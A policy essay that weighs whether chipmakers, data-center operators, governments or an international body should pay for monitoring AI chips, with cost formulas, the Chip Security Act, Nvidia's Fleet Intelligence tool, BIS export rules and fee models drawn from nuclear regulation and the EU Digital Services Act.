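# Who Should Pay for Monitoring AI Chips and Inspecting Data Centers

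## What has to be paid for when AI chips and data centers are monitored

AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. They are usually data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), and Nvidia sells about half of them. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, and their computing power, or "compute," limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some researchers have drafted international agreements that would go further and limit what anyone may do with such chips. Either kind of rule works only if somebody can check where the chips are or how their owners use them, and checking costs money.

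The usual argument for regulating chips rather than data or algorithms, repeated in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, a government can block the sale of a chip, and engineers can count the operations a chip performs. The supply chain is also narrow. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, describes how one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory inside them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A requirement on a handful of companies therefore reaches almost every new chip. The main exception is China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips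 in 2025.

### What monitoring consists of

The simplest check is of a chip's location. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a chip that periodically answers a "ping" from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. With a few well-placed servers, an official can confirm that a chip is outside China without learning its exact address or anything about its work. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because network congestion also delays signals. The chip also has to sign its reply cryptographically, or another computer could answer in its place. Engineers call a chip's signed statement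 about its identity or state an attestation. They call any function of this sort, whether in the chip's hardware, firmware or accompanying software, an on-chip feature.

Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. But Ansari points out that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Cloud companies also keep records of chip-hours and power draw for billing. Software trained on signals like these has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a data center operator trying to disguise the work.

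When parties distrust each other, records of chip or data-center activity need protection. Secure logging keeps these records so that nobody can alter them afterwards without detection. Similarly, tamper-evident seals and enclosures protect equipment by ensuring that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find.

Another cost is inspectors, who visit a data center to count racks of chips, examine seals and read logs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes such visits among ten ways of catching violations, alongside satellite imagery, customs data and whistleblowers. According to the paper, a visit can establish how big a data center is, but to detect a forbidden training run the inspectors would probably also need chips that keep activity logs. Inspectors are therefore only a partial substitute for such hardware, and an agreement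 that restricts training may require paying for both.

### Two settings, two questions

Rules already exist in one setting, US export control, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them. BIS has to detect diversion, in which a chip sold to an approved buyer ends up with a prohibited one. In 2024 CNAS judged that neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip once it had left the country. A smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into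 China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

A location check provides much of the evidence needed to tell whether chips have been diverted. It would have been useful in the Malaysian case, where the chips were moved after inspectors had seen them in the right place.

International agreements to monitor AI chips exist only as proposals. Under most of them, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Wasil and colleagues expect such an agreement to target two violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. The most demanding draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP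 (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs) and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This limit would apply to many university clusters and small companies, which would have to accept monitoring or move their chips to a site that already has it.

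Another design relies more on equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme with narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data center, plus one "mutually verified" data center, which both sides have checked and which can run computations on private data without exposing it. They think such a scheme could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort, though some agreements would need major investment to build and install the equipment.

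The two settings differ in cost for at least two reasons. One is technical maturity. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations, are the least developed; he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development for on-chip mechanisms, then another four years before enough chips carry them. The other is coverage. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Export enforcement concerns the chips that leave the US, a minority of the total. An agreement between the US and China would have to cover the American majority as well, and Huawei's chips too. (The gap narrows if chipmakers find it easier to put the same feature into every chip than to make a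 separate version for export.)

### The parts of the bill

The direct costs fit into a short formula:

total = F + cN + sM + wI

| Term | What the money buys | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed development: designing and testing on-chip features, logging equipment and inspection methods | Once, apart from redesigns |
| cN | The added cost per chip (c) times the number of chips (N) | Whenever new chips enter the system |
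| sM | The cost of equipping one site (s) times the number of sites (M) | When a site joins, and again when equipment needs replacing |
| wI | The yearly cost of one inspector (w), including travel and training, times the number of inspectors (I) | Every year |

Only the inspectors' term recurs in full each year. In the first year, N and M count all the chips and sites that the rules cover; after that, they count only additions and replacements. The formula is crude and has no term for running costs, such as the servers that send pings, so these must be added to F each year. It does show where small changes matter. Raising c by one dollar across 20 million chips adds $20 million, which would put $200,000 of equipment into each of 100 data centers or employ 100 inspectors for a year at $200,000 each. These round numbers are illustrative, but with realistic ones too, a cheap feature in every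 chip can cost more than elaborate equipment at every large site.

Slower computing is potentially the largest of the monitoring costs that no one is invoiced for. One proposed design places an extra "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, so that all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. Ansari notes that no published work has settled how much this would reduce performance.

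Downtime is another cost, because an operator may have to stop machines while inspectors open a cabinet or replace a seal. CNAS describes a scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or shuts off once it has used up its license. A late renewal would idle hardware worth millions of dollars.

Monitoring can also expose secrets. Data centers hold AI companies' trained models and their customers' data, and some hold government work. Scher and colleagues, who favor intrusive verification, list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. This risk is hard to price in advance because it is a small chance of a very large loss.

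### How large the numbers are

Leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The H100 sold for $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times the price of Nvidia's 2016 flagship, and prices have tended to rise with each generation. These prices exclude servers, networking and the building, which add substantially to the cost, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database.

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Analysts often measure computing power instead, in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3. The total sold by the end of 2025 was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI guesses that some 16 million were operating. The two counts have since been diverging. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips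 it makes with Google, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. The formula depends on the number of chips, because a chip twice as powerful still needs only one location feature. The cost of on-chip features should therefore grow more slowly than computing power does.

The stock of chips to be monitored will keep growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the cumulative total has kept the same pace, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, though this is a rough extrapolation. Replacing old chips also adds to the number that must be fitted with monitoring features. Google puts the useful life of its servers and networking equipment at about six years, so whoever funds a monitoring system for decades would have to pay for on-chip features several times.

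Data centers are fewer than chips but harder to count. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest is presumably spread over many smaller sites, so each additional percentage point of coverage would require more sites than the last.

These costs compare with a very large flow of investment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance and finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, with a trillion dollars likely in 2027. The 2026 figure is nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Including a fifth company could bring the total to $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Not all of this money buys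 AI chips, since about 35% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on data centers and Amazon's total includes other parts of its business.

A monitoring program that cost $1 billion a year would equal about 0.14% of what those four companies are spending. A feature that slowed every chip by 1% would waste about $7 billion of that spending if all of it went to AI computing. An estimate that counts a proposal's direct costs but not the lost performance may therefore leave out most of the expense.

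### Who might pay, and who ends up paying

Four groups could pay for monitoring. Chipmakers such as Nvidia could develop the monitoring features and build them in at their own expense, as a condition of selling the chips. Data-center operators and the companies that buy compute from them could pay for equipment and inspections, either through fees or by meeting the requirements themselves. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. National governments could use tax revenue to pay for their own enforcement or for inspections on their territory. An international body could pay from a common budget funded by assessed contributions, which are payments that each member state owes under an agreed formula.

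Whoever pays a cost may pass some of it on to others. Economists use the term "cost incidence" for who is worse off because of a cost once prices have adjusted. Suppose a new on-chip feature costs Nvidia $100 per chip and Nvidia raises its price by $80 in response. Nvidia pays the full $100 but is only $20 worse off on each chip it sells, and the buyer bears the other $80. If the buyer is a cloud company that then raises its hourly rates, the AI developers who rent its machines bear part of that $80.

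## The case for making chipmakers pay

Chipmakers would have to do some of the work no matter who paid for it. A modern AI chip runs only firmware that its designer has cryptographically signed, so neither BIS nor a customer can add a location check to an Nvidia chip's firmware without Nvidia's cooperation. Much of what such a check needs is already in place. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, who cites Nvidia's documentation as evidence that its processors already hold the cryptographic key needed.

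A chipmaker can also spread the cost over many chips. If Nvidia spent $10 million developing a location check and put it into five million chips, the cost would be $2 per chip. These numbers are illustrative, and $10 million may be too high, since Transformer cites research suggesting that the firmware update could cost less than $1 million. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, was about 75% in its 2025 fiscal year. A government would also need to deal with only a handful of chip designers.

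CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the American research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, campaigns for this arrangement. Its slogan, in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, is "Companies—not the government—prove their chips remain in authorized locations." One reason it gives is that BIS lacks the staff and money to stop smuggling by itself. *The Chip Security Act*, a companion page of replies to critics, also cites privacy. Companies would hold the location data and notify officials only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, so no agency would receive a live feed.

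The campaign also makes a moral argument, quoting David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable." If he is right, chipmakers earn money from the problem that monitoring is supposed to solve. That is a good reason to make them pay for the monitoring, but also a reason to be wary of letting them run the checks. The argument from high margins seems weaker. Nvidia could absorb the cost, but a company with that much pricing power could also pass it on to customers.

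### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, is the main attempt to turn this case into law. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it with six colleagues in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it requires "advanced chip manufacturers" to detect and prevent smuggling, but the bill's text is less clear about who has to pay.

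The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the annual defense bill on June 28. It covers chips and computers that US export rules already classify as advanced AI hardware, if their makers design or market them for data centers. Ordinary central processors and network-switch chips are exempt, as is everything inside the United States. Any covered product that leaves the country or changes hands abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it.

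Three mechanisms appear by name:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the destination that the US approved;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it still controls its chips and can account for all of them (a company's statement, in this case, and not a chip's);
- ping-based location checks, using secure software or firmware and a trusted server.

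Commerce could also accept anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips, and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

These options assign the work to different people. With a ping, the chipmaker writes and maintains the firmware. An attestation might come from an American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia, for example, which would leave the chipmaker with almost nothing to do. An audit requires someone to travel to the site and count the chips, and the amendment does not specify who hires that person. Commerce's choice of mechanism will therefore largely determine who pays.

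The amendment narrows the field a little by exempting companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, which leaves the designers. But Commerce would have to ask for public comment on which "categories of persons" the requirement covers, and could demand records from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the products. Commerce could not use the law to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. That would keep the chipmaker's share of the cost mostly to software.

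The bill has become less demanding of chipmakers since its first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original ones. The table also includes the June amendment.

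| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, committee version | June 2026, defense bill amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations to Congress |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 |
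| Reports to BIS | Export license holders must report credible information about a wrong location, diversion or tampering | Commerce's rule must require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is undiverted | Commerce's rule may require such a report |
| Stronger features later | Assessment within one year; Commerce "shall" then require what it finds appropriate | Assessment within two years; Commerce "may" require it | As in March |

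The first row matters most for who pays. In May 2025 every exported chip needed location verification, so in practice chipmakers had to supply it. Since March 2026 an audit or a company's attestation could be enough, and both are more naturally the operator's responsibility.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, suspects that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines. Rehman also objects that the bill requires "periodic" audits but no surprise visits, so an operator could move chips before the auditors arrive. The Malaysian smuggler moved chips after an audit. A mandate that allows scheduled visits would save chipmakers money but might not catch that kind of smuggling.

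Congress has not yet passed the bill, but is close. Huizenga had drafted an amendment to attach it to the previous year's defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). By mid-July 2026 lawmakers were trying again, along with two other export measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add all three measures to the final package. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his approval was the last one needed, and the text is likely to appear within days.

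That article summarizes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which suggests that the act still allows a choice of mechanisms, though negotiators may have changed the details. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. If this one becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, exporters will have until about December 2027 to comply.

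### What Nvidia already does at its own expense

Nvidia has begun to do part of this without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool dates from 2025 and lets a customer prove the identity and location of its chips. BIS uses the resulting records in its audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

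Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about one in 200 of the AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. The new rule will raise the number monitored, but it does not cover companies that buy chips for their own use.

Nvidia pays to develop the software. Judging by APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*, it also pays for servers that the location check relies on. It checks customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there, presumably at its own expense, and is hiring a chief compliance officer. Customers have less visible costs, since a neocloud has to install the software, keep it running and deal with any discrepancies it reveals. The neocloud also benefits, because the same tool monitors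 the health of its GPUs, which a well-run data center would want to do anyway.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin about the compliance burden on his customers. He objected mainly to a separate BIS rule from November, which requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" that was "time consuming." He was much happier about Fleet Intelligence, and would promise to install it if that helped his customers get approval for their GPUs. For a reseller in his position, a delayed shipment probably costs more than the monitoring.

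The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." At the December 3 hearing, Faisal reports, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia therefore has one less excuse for not paying, since it no longer disputes that there is smuggling to detect. Senators seemed unwilling to rely on the company's goodwill. Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight," according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

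Senator Jim Banks complained at the same hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his, the Gain AI Act. Huang said he did not recall the comment that Banks put to him. The bill concerned who could buy chips and did not involve tracking them. But if Banks's figure is right, Nvidia spent at least five times as much opposing one sales restriction as the low estimate for a location-check update. This is some evidence that engineering costs are not chipmakers' main worry.

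### Easier exports as a reward

If chipmakers care about market access, the government could use it to reward them. Burga, of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, proposes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that BIS set looser export limits for chips with good security features and tighter ones for chips without them. The proposal builds on an exemption in the January 2025 export rules that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license.

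Under the proposal, BIS would cut the limit to 200 in countries it trusts less or suspects of diversion. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the limit of 1,700. To earn the certificate, a maker would have to show that its chip lets officials regularly verify where it is, or that the chip becomes much less useful for forbidden work such as training certain AI models. Either feature would also have to resist tampering or reveal it.

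At Burga's prices, 200 chips are worth $5 million, so certification would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in sales for each customer that wanted the full quota. A maker with even one such customer could quickly recover the cost of a cheap firmware update. The reward exists only because BIS would first tighten controls on less secure chips, and Burga openly acknowledges that the proposal loosens none.

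Burga says this would work "without additional government spending." Chip firms would carry the burden of proof and run or fund the tests of their own security features. The testing would therefore not add to government spending, but BIS would still have to judge the applications and read regular compliance reports. Burga describes the agency as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and expects it to borrow expertise from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan may not need a new appropriation, but it would add work for officials who already have little time.

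Burga thinks it is reasonable to require every chipmaker to add location checks, which can use functions that advanced chips already have. Other features still need years of research, and a mandate might force companies to ship something that slows their chips or costs too much. An incentive lets them wait until the feature is ready. BIS used a similar incentive in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from some export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

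The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule behind the 1,700-chip exemption, so the specific numbers are out of date, but the idea still applies. Four of the five countries in the November 2026 licensing rule were on Burga's list of likely diversion hotspots, and a quicker license for tracked chips would have much the same effect as a higher quota. Similarly, the June amendment would have Commerce recommend changes to export controls that allow "more flexibility" over where chips with security mechanisms can go.

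### Objections from industry and its allies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster, who worked as a physicist and has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

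Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection of a private meeting is not strong evidence by itself. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and the CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Fleet Intelligence makes it even harder to call the technology "infeasible". Calling it "untested" is more defensible, because most customers who install the tool are not trying to deceive it, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling.

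Burga has a partial answer. A smuggler can easily take a chip offline, but the chip then stops confirming its location, so investigators know to look into it. Faking a location outside China is much harder to do at scale. This works only if officials follow up on the chips that stop reporting, which again takes staff.

Trade associations have also asked for a full feasibility review and for validation of the technology "at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this is a catch-22, because the same groups oppose the deployment that would produce the evidence. The June amendment would let Commerce avoid this problem by staging the rollout, starting with the riskiest destinations.

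The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more concerned about security. AI chips have a protected area, the trusted execution environment, which keeps data safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. In the institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that using this area for location checks would add a communication path that attackers could use to get in. Attackers could also target the 39 to 500 servers that send the pings, by flooding them with traffic or manipulating the delays they measure.

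Supporters reply that chips already send signed attestations to outside parties, and that the location software would run separately from a customer's work and could not read any data. This answers the claim that tracking amounts to spyware, but it does not show that the new code would be free of bugs, and a flaw in firmware that runs on millions of chips could cost far more than the firmware itself. An attack on the servers seems less worrying, since it would most likely cause many compliant chips to fail their checks, and the June amendment requires Commerce to allow reasonable time for repairs. Operators of especially sensitive sites could choose audits instead, but then whoever pays the auditors would bear the cost, rather than the chipmaker.

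Lost sales could cost chipmakers much more than engineering or repairs. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, 30 missed sales would cost Nvidia $1.02 million in revenue, more than the low estimate for the entire firmware update. Transformer describes the fear that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. The CAIS Action Fund, however, thinks tracking would increase exports, because without it the government can only block shipments to whole regions or tolerate smuggling.

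Both effects are plausible, and nobody has good data on which is larger. Rudometkin's customers would accept tracking to get chips sooner. A government that fears American control over its data centers might refuse it, even though the bill gives Commerce no power to require kill switches. Foster may have made that fear harder to calm by planning a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU could not connect until its operating license had been verified.

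Finally, a requirement on American chipmakers does not apply to their foreign competitors. Huawei's market share is small, so this gap is modest for now, but each cost Washington adds to American chips helps Huawei a little. The June amendment would have Commerce assess foreign competition every year. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with the foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before issuing a waiver.

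A waiver protects American sales, but it means fewer chips are monitored. That might be tolerable in export enforcement, but not in an agreement between the US and China. For such an agreement, China would have to impose a similar requirement on Huawei, and the US would have to extend its own to chips inside the country.

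## The case for making data-center operators and compute buyers pay

A requirement on data-center operators applies to Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. It also covers the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies had already bought by late 2025, which a rule about new sales would miss.

Operators also control the data center, so nobody can seal a rack, attach a logging device or count chips without their cooperation. The operator knows best which machines it can stop and when, and if it pays for the work, it has a reason to do it cheaply, for example by replacing seals while machines are already down for repairs. It also has information that a chip cannot report, such as where its customers are. A location check can show that a GPU is in Malaysia, but not that the customer renting it is in Shanghai.

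Another argument is fairness, since companies that buy compute on a large scale profit from it and their purchases are the reason for inspections. A worldwide charge proportional to compute would fall mostly on companies that can afford it. The five largest owners have about 71% of AI compute and would pay the same share of the total. The argument is weaker for export controls, because smugglers create much of the need for monitoring but would pay nothing, while honest operators would fund the search for them.

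### Duties, fees and levies

A government could charge operators in three ways:

- It could impose duties that operators meet at their own expense, such as keeping logs, screening customers and hosting inspectors. No money reaches the government, so the total cost is hard to see.
- It could charge a fee for each license or inspection, to cover its staff's time. An operator that needs more visits would pay more.
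- It could collect a levy on each chip bought or held, or on each hour of compute rented. The money would go into a pool, which could also pay for investigating companies that hide their chips.

What a levy is charged on affects who escapes it. A levy on rented computing hours would miss Google's use of its own chips to train its own models. A levy on chip sales would be easy to collect because there are few sellers, but it would raise nothing from chips already installed. A yearly charge on the chips each company holds would avoid both problems. It would require a reliable register of who has which chips, but inspectors would need one anyway.

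No published proposal has worked out a levy for AI inspections, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose inspections cost $100 million a year and cover 10 million chips:

levy per chip = yearly inspection budget ÷ chips covered = $100 million ÷ 10 million = $10 a year

A levy of $10 per chip a year is 0.03% of the H100's launch price of $34,000. Over a six-year life it adds up to $60, or 0.18%. Spread over every hour of those six years, the levy is about a tenth of a cent, while the purchase price alone is about 65 cents. Even a budget of $1 billion would mean only $100 per chip a year.

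A narrower program would cost more per chip. About 18% of AI compute, or roughly 2.9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, has gone to countries other than the US and China. If the levy applied only to those chips, raising the same $100 million would cost $35 per H100-equivalent each year, or 0.1% of the launch price. The levy would still be small, and it would fall as the number of chips grew, unless the inspection budget grew as quickly.

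The amount owed also depends on whether the fee is charged per chip or by computing power. Broadcom shipped 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Their owner would owe $8 million a year at $10 per chip, but $20 million at $10 per H100-equivalent. Charging by computing power seems fairer if the aim is to make people pay for the risk they create. But the cost of an inspection depends more on the number of sites and machines than on how fast the chips are.

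### What US rules already require of operators

US export rules rely on legal obligations. Under the validated end-user program for data centers, which BIS created in October 2024, exporters can send AI chips to a foreign data center that BIS has approved without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator accepts a long list of obligations, set out in the Federal Register (2024).

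An applicant has to describe its physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting, and plans for logging and monitoring. It also has to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevents this. After approval, it must report to BIS twice a year on which chips it has received and how it and each of its customers are using their compute. US officials can review the records on site. The host government also has to give Washington assurances that the technology will be used safely and securely.

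BIS estimated that it would receive ten applications and that each would take 29.4 minutes. That is about five hours for the whole industry, or $500 at $100 an hour. The estimate comes from a form that BIS uses for license applications of all kinds, and it cannot plausibly include the cost of writing a cybersecurity plan, let alone carrying it out. BIS also did not analyze the effect on small businesses. The law did not require it to, because BIS could issue the rule without first asking for public comment.

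A later estimate has the same weakness. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS expected the change to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application, although the same document gives an average of 29.7 minutes for the form. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. BIS did not estimate the cost of the testing or the screening, and counted only a "minimal increase" in paperwork for reporting the test results.

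The newest duties cover renting out computing capacity. From 2009 BIS held that selling cloud computing capacity was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent the use of chips in a third country's data center, even if no one could have shipped it those chips without a license. BIS ended much of that freedom on November 19, 2026. The aim was to stop companies from using such data centers to get around existing restrictions, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

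Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data center takes on such customers later, the owner or operator must get the license. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions." Operators must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Online retailers' and social media companies' recommendation systems are exempt.

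The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, worth $26 million at the launch price. The threshold applies to the compute provided to the restricted customers, and BIS adds together the compute of sites that share work over a network. A large cloud company with no Chinese customers needs no license under this part of the rule, but it still has to check that it has none.

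Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. This could cost far more than the paperwork, because a cloud company makes money by moving spare capacity to whoever wants it. With two pools, chips in one can sit idle while customers wait for chips in the other.

Operators pay for their own compliance, while American taxpayers pay the officials who read the reports and make the visits. BIS cannot easily change this because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for these rules, forbids it to charge for processing applications. Congress would have to amend the law before BIS could fund itself from application fees.

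### Two regulators that charge the companies they oversee

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, shows how fees could work. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from applicants and license holders, apart from some excluded activities. It bills them by the hour, at roughly $300, for reviewing their applications and inspecting their sites. A yearly fee covers costs that the NRC cannot assign to a single company. For large power reactors the calculation is approximately:

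yearly fee per reactor = (budget for overseeing reactors − expected hourly charges) ÷ number of reactors

In recent years the yearly fee has been about $5 million per reactor. The same split would suit AI monitoring, with hourly charges for visits and a yearly fee for shared costs such as developing inspection methods. When old reactors close, the owners of the remaining ones have to cover the shared costs, and in 2019 Congress responded to complaints about rising fees by capping the yearly fee. The number of AI chips, by contrast, is growing, so an inspectorate could expect its shared costs per chip to fall.

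The NRC has also had to defend its fees in court. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium for reactor fuel, complained that foreign competition prevented it from passing the fee on to customers. The NRC had exempted universities partly because they could not pass the fee on, and in 1993 a federal appeals court told the agency to explain why it would not consider the same argument from Allied-Signal. The court left the fee rule in force in the meantime. Small cloud companies with foreign competitors could make the same complaint about an AI fee.

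The European Union's Digital Services Act is an example closer to the technology industry. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that this is "a size test" and implies no wrongdoing. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes how the European Commission supervises these services itself and leaves smaller ones to national authorities. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list in August 2026.

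Companies on the list pay for the supervision. In simplified form:

company's fee = Commission's supervision costs × company's share of users, up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income

Meta expected to pay €11 million in DSA fees for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That would buy a few hundred H100s. The 0.05% is a ceiling, though some coverage, such as Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025), describes it as the levy itself.

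Meta and TikTok objected partly to the ceiling, arguing that a platform with many users but no profits would pay nothing while profitable companies paid too much. An AI levy with a similar ceiling would have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because young AI companies and neoclouds often run losses while using very large numbers of chips. A ceiling based on revenue or chip spending would avoid this.

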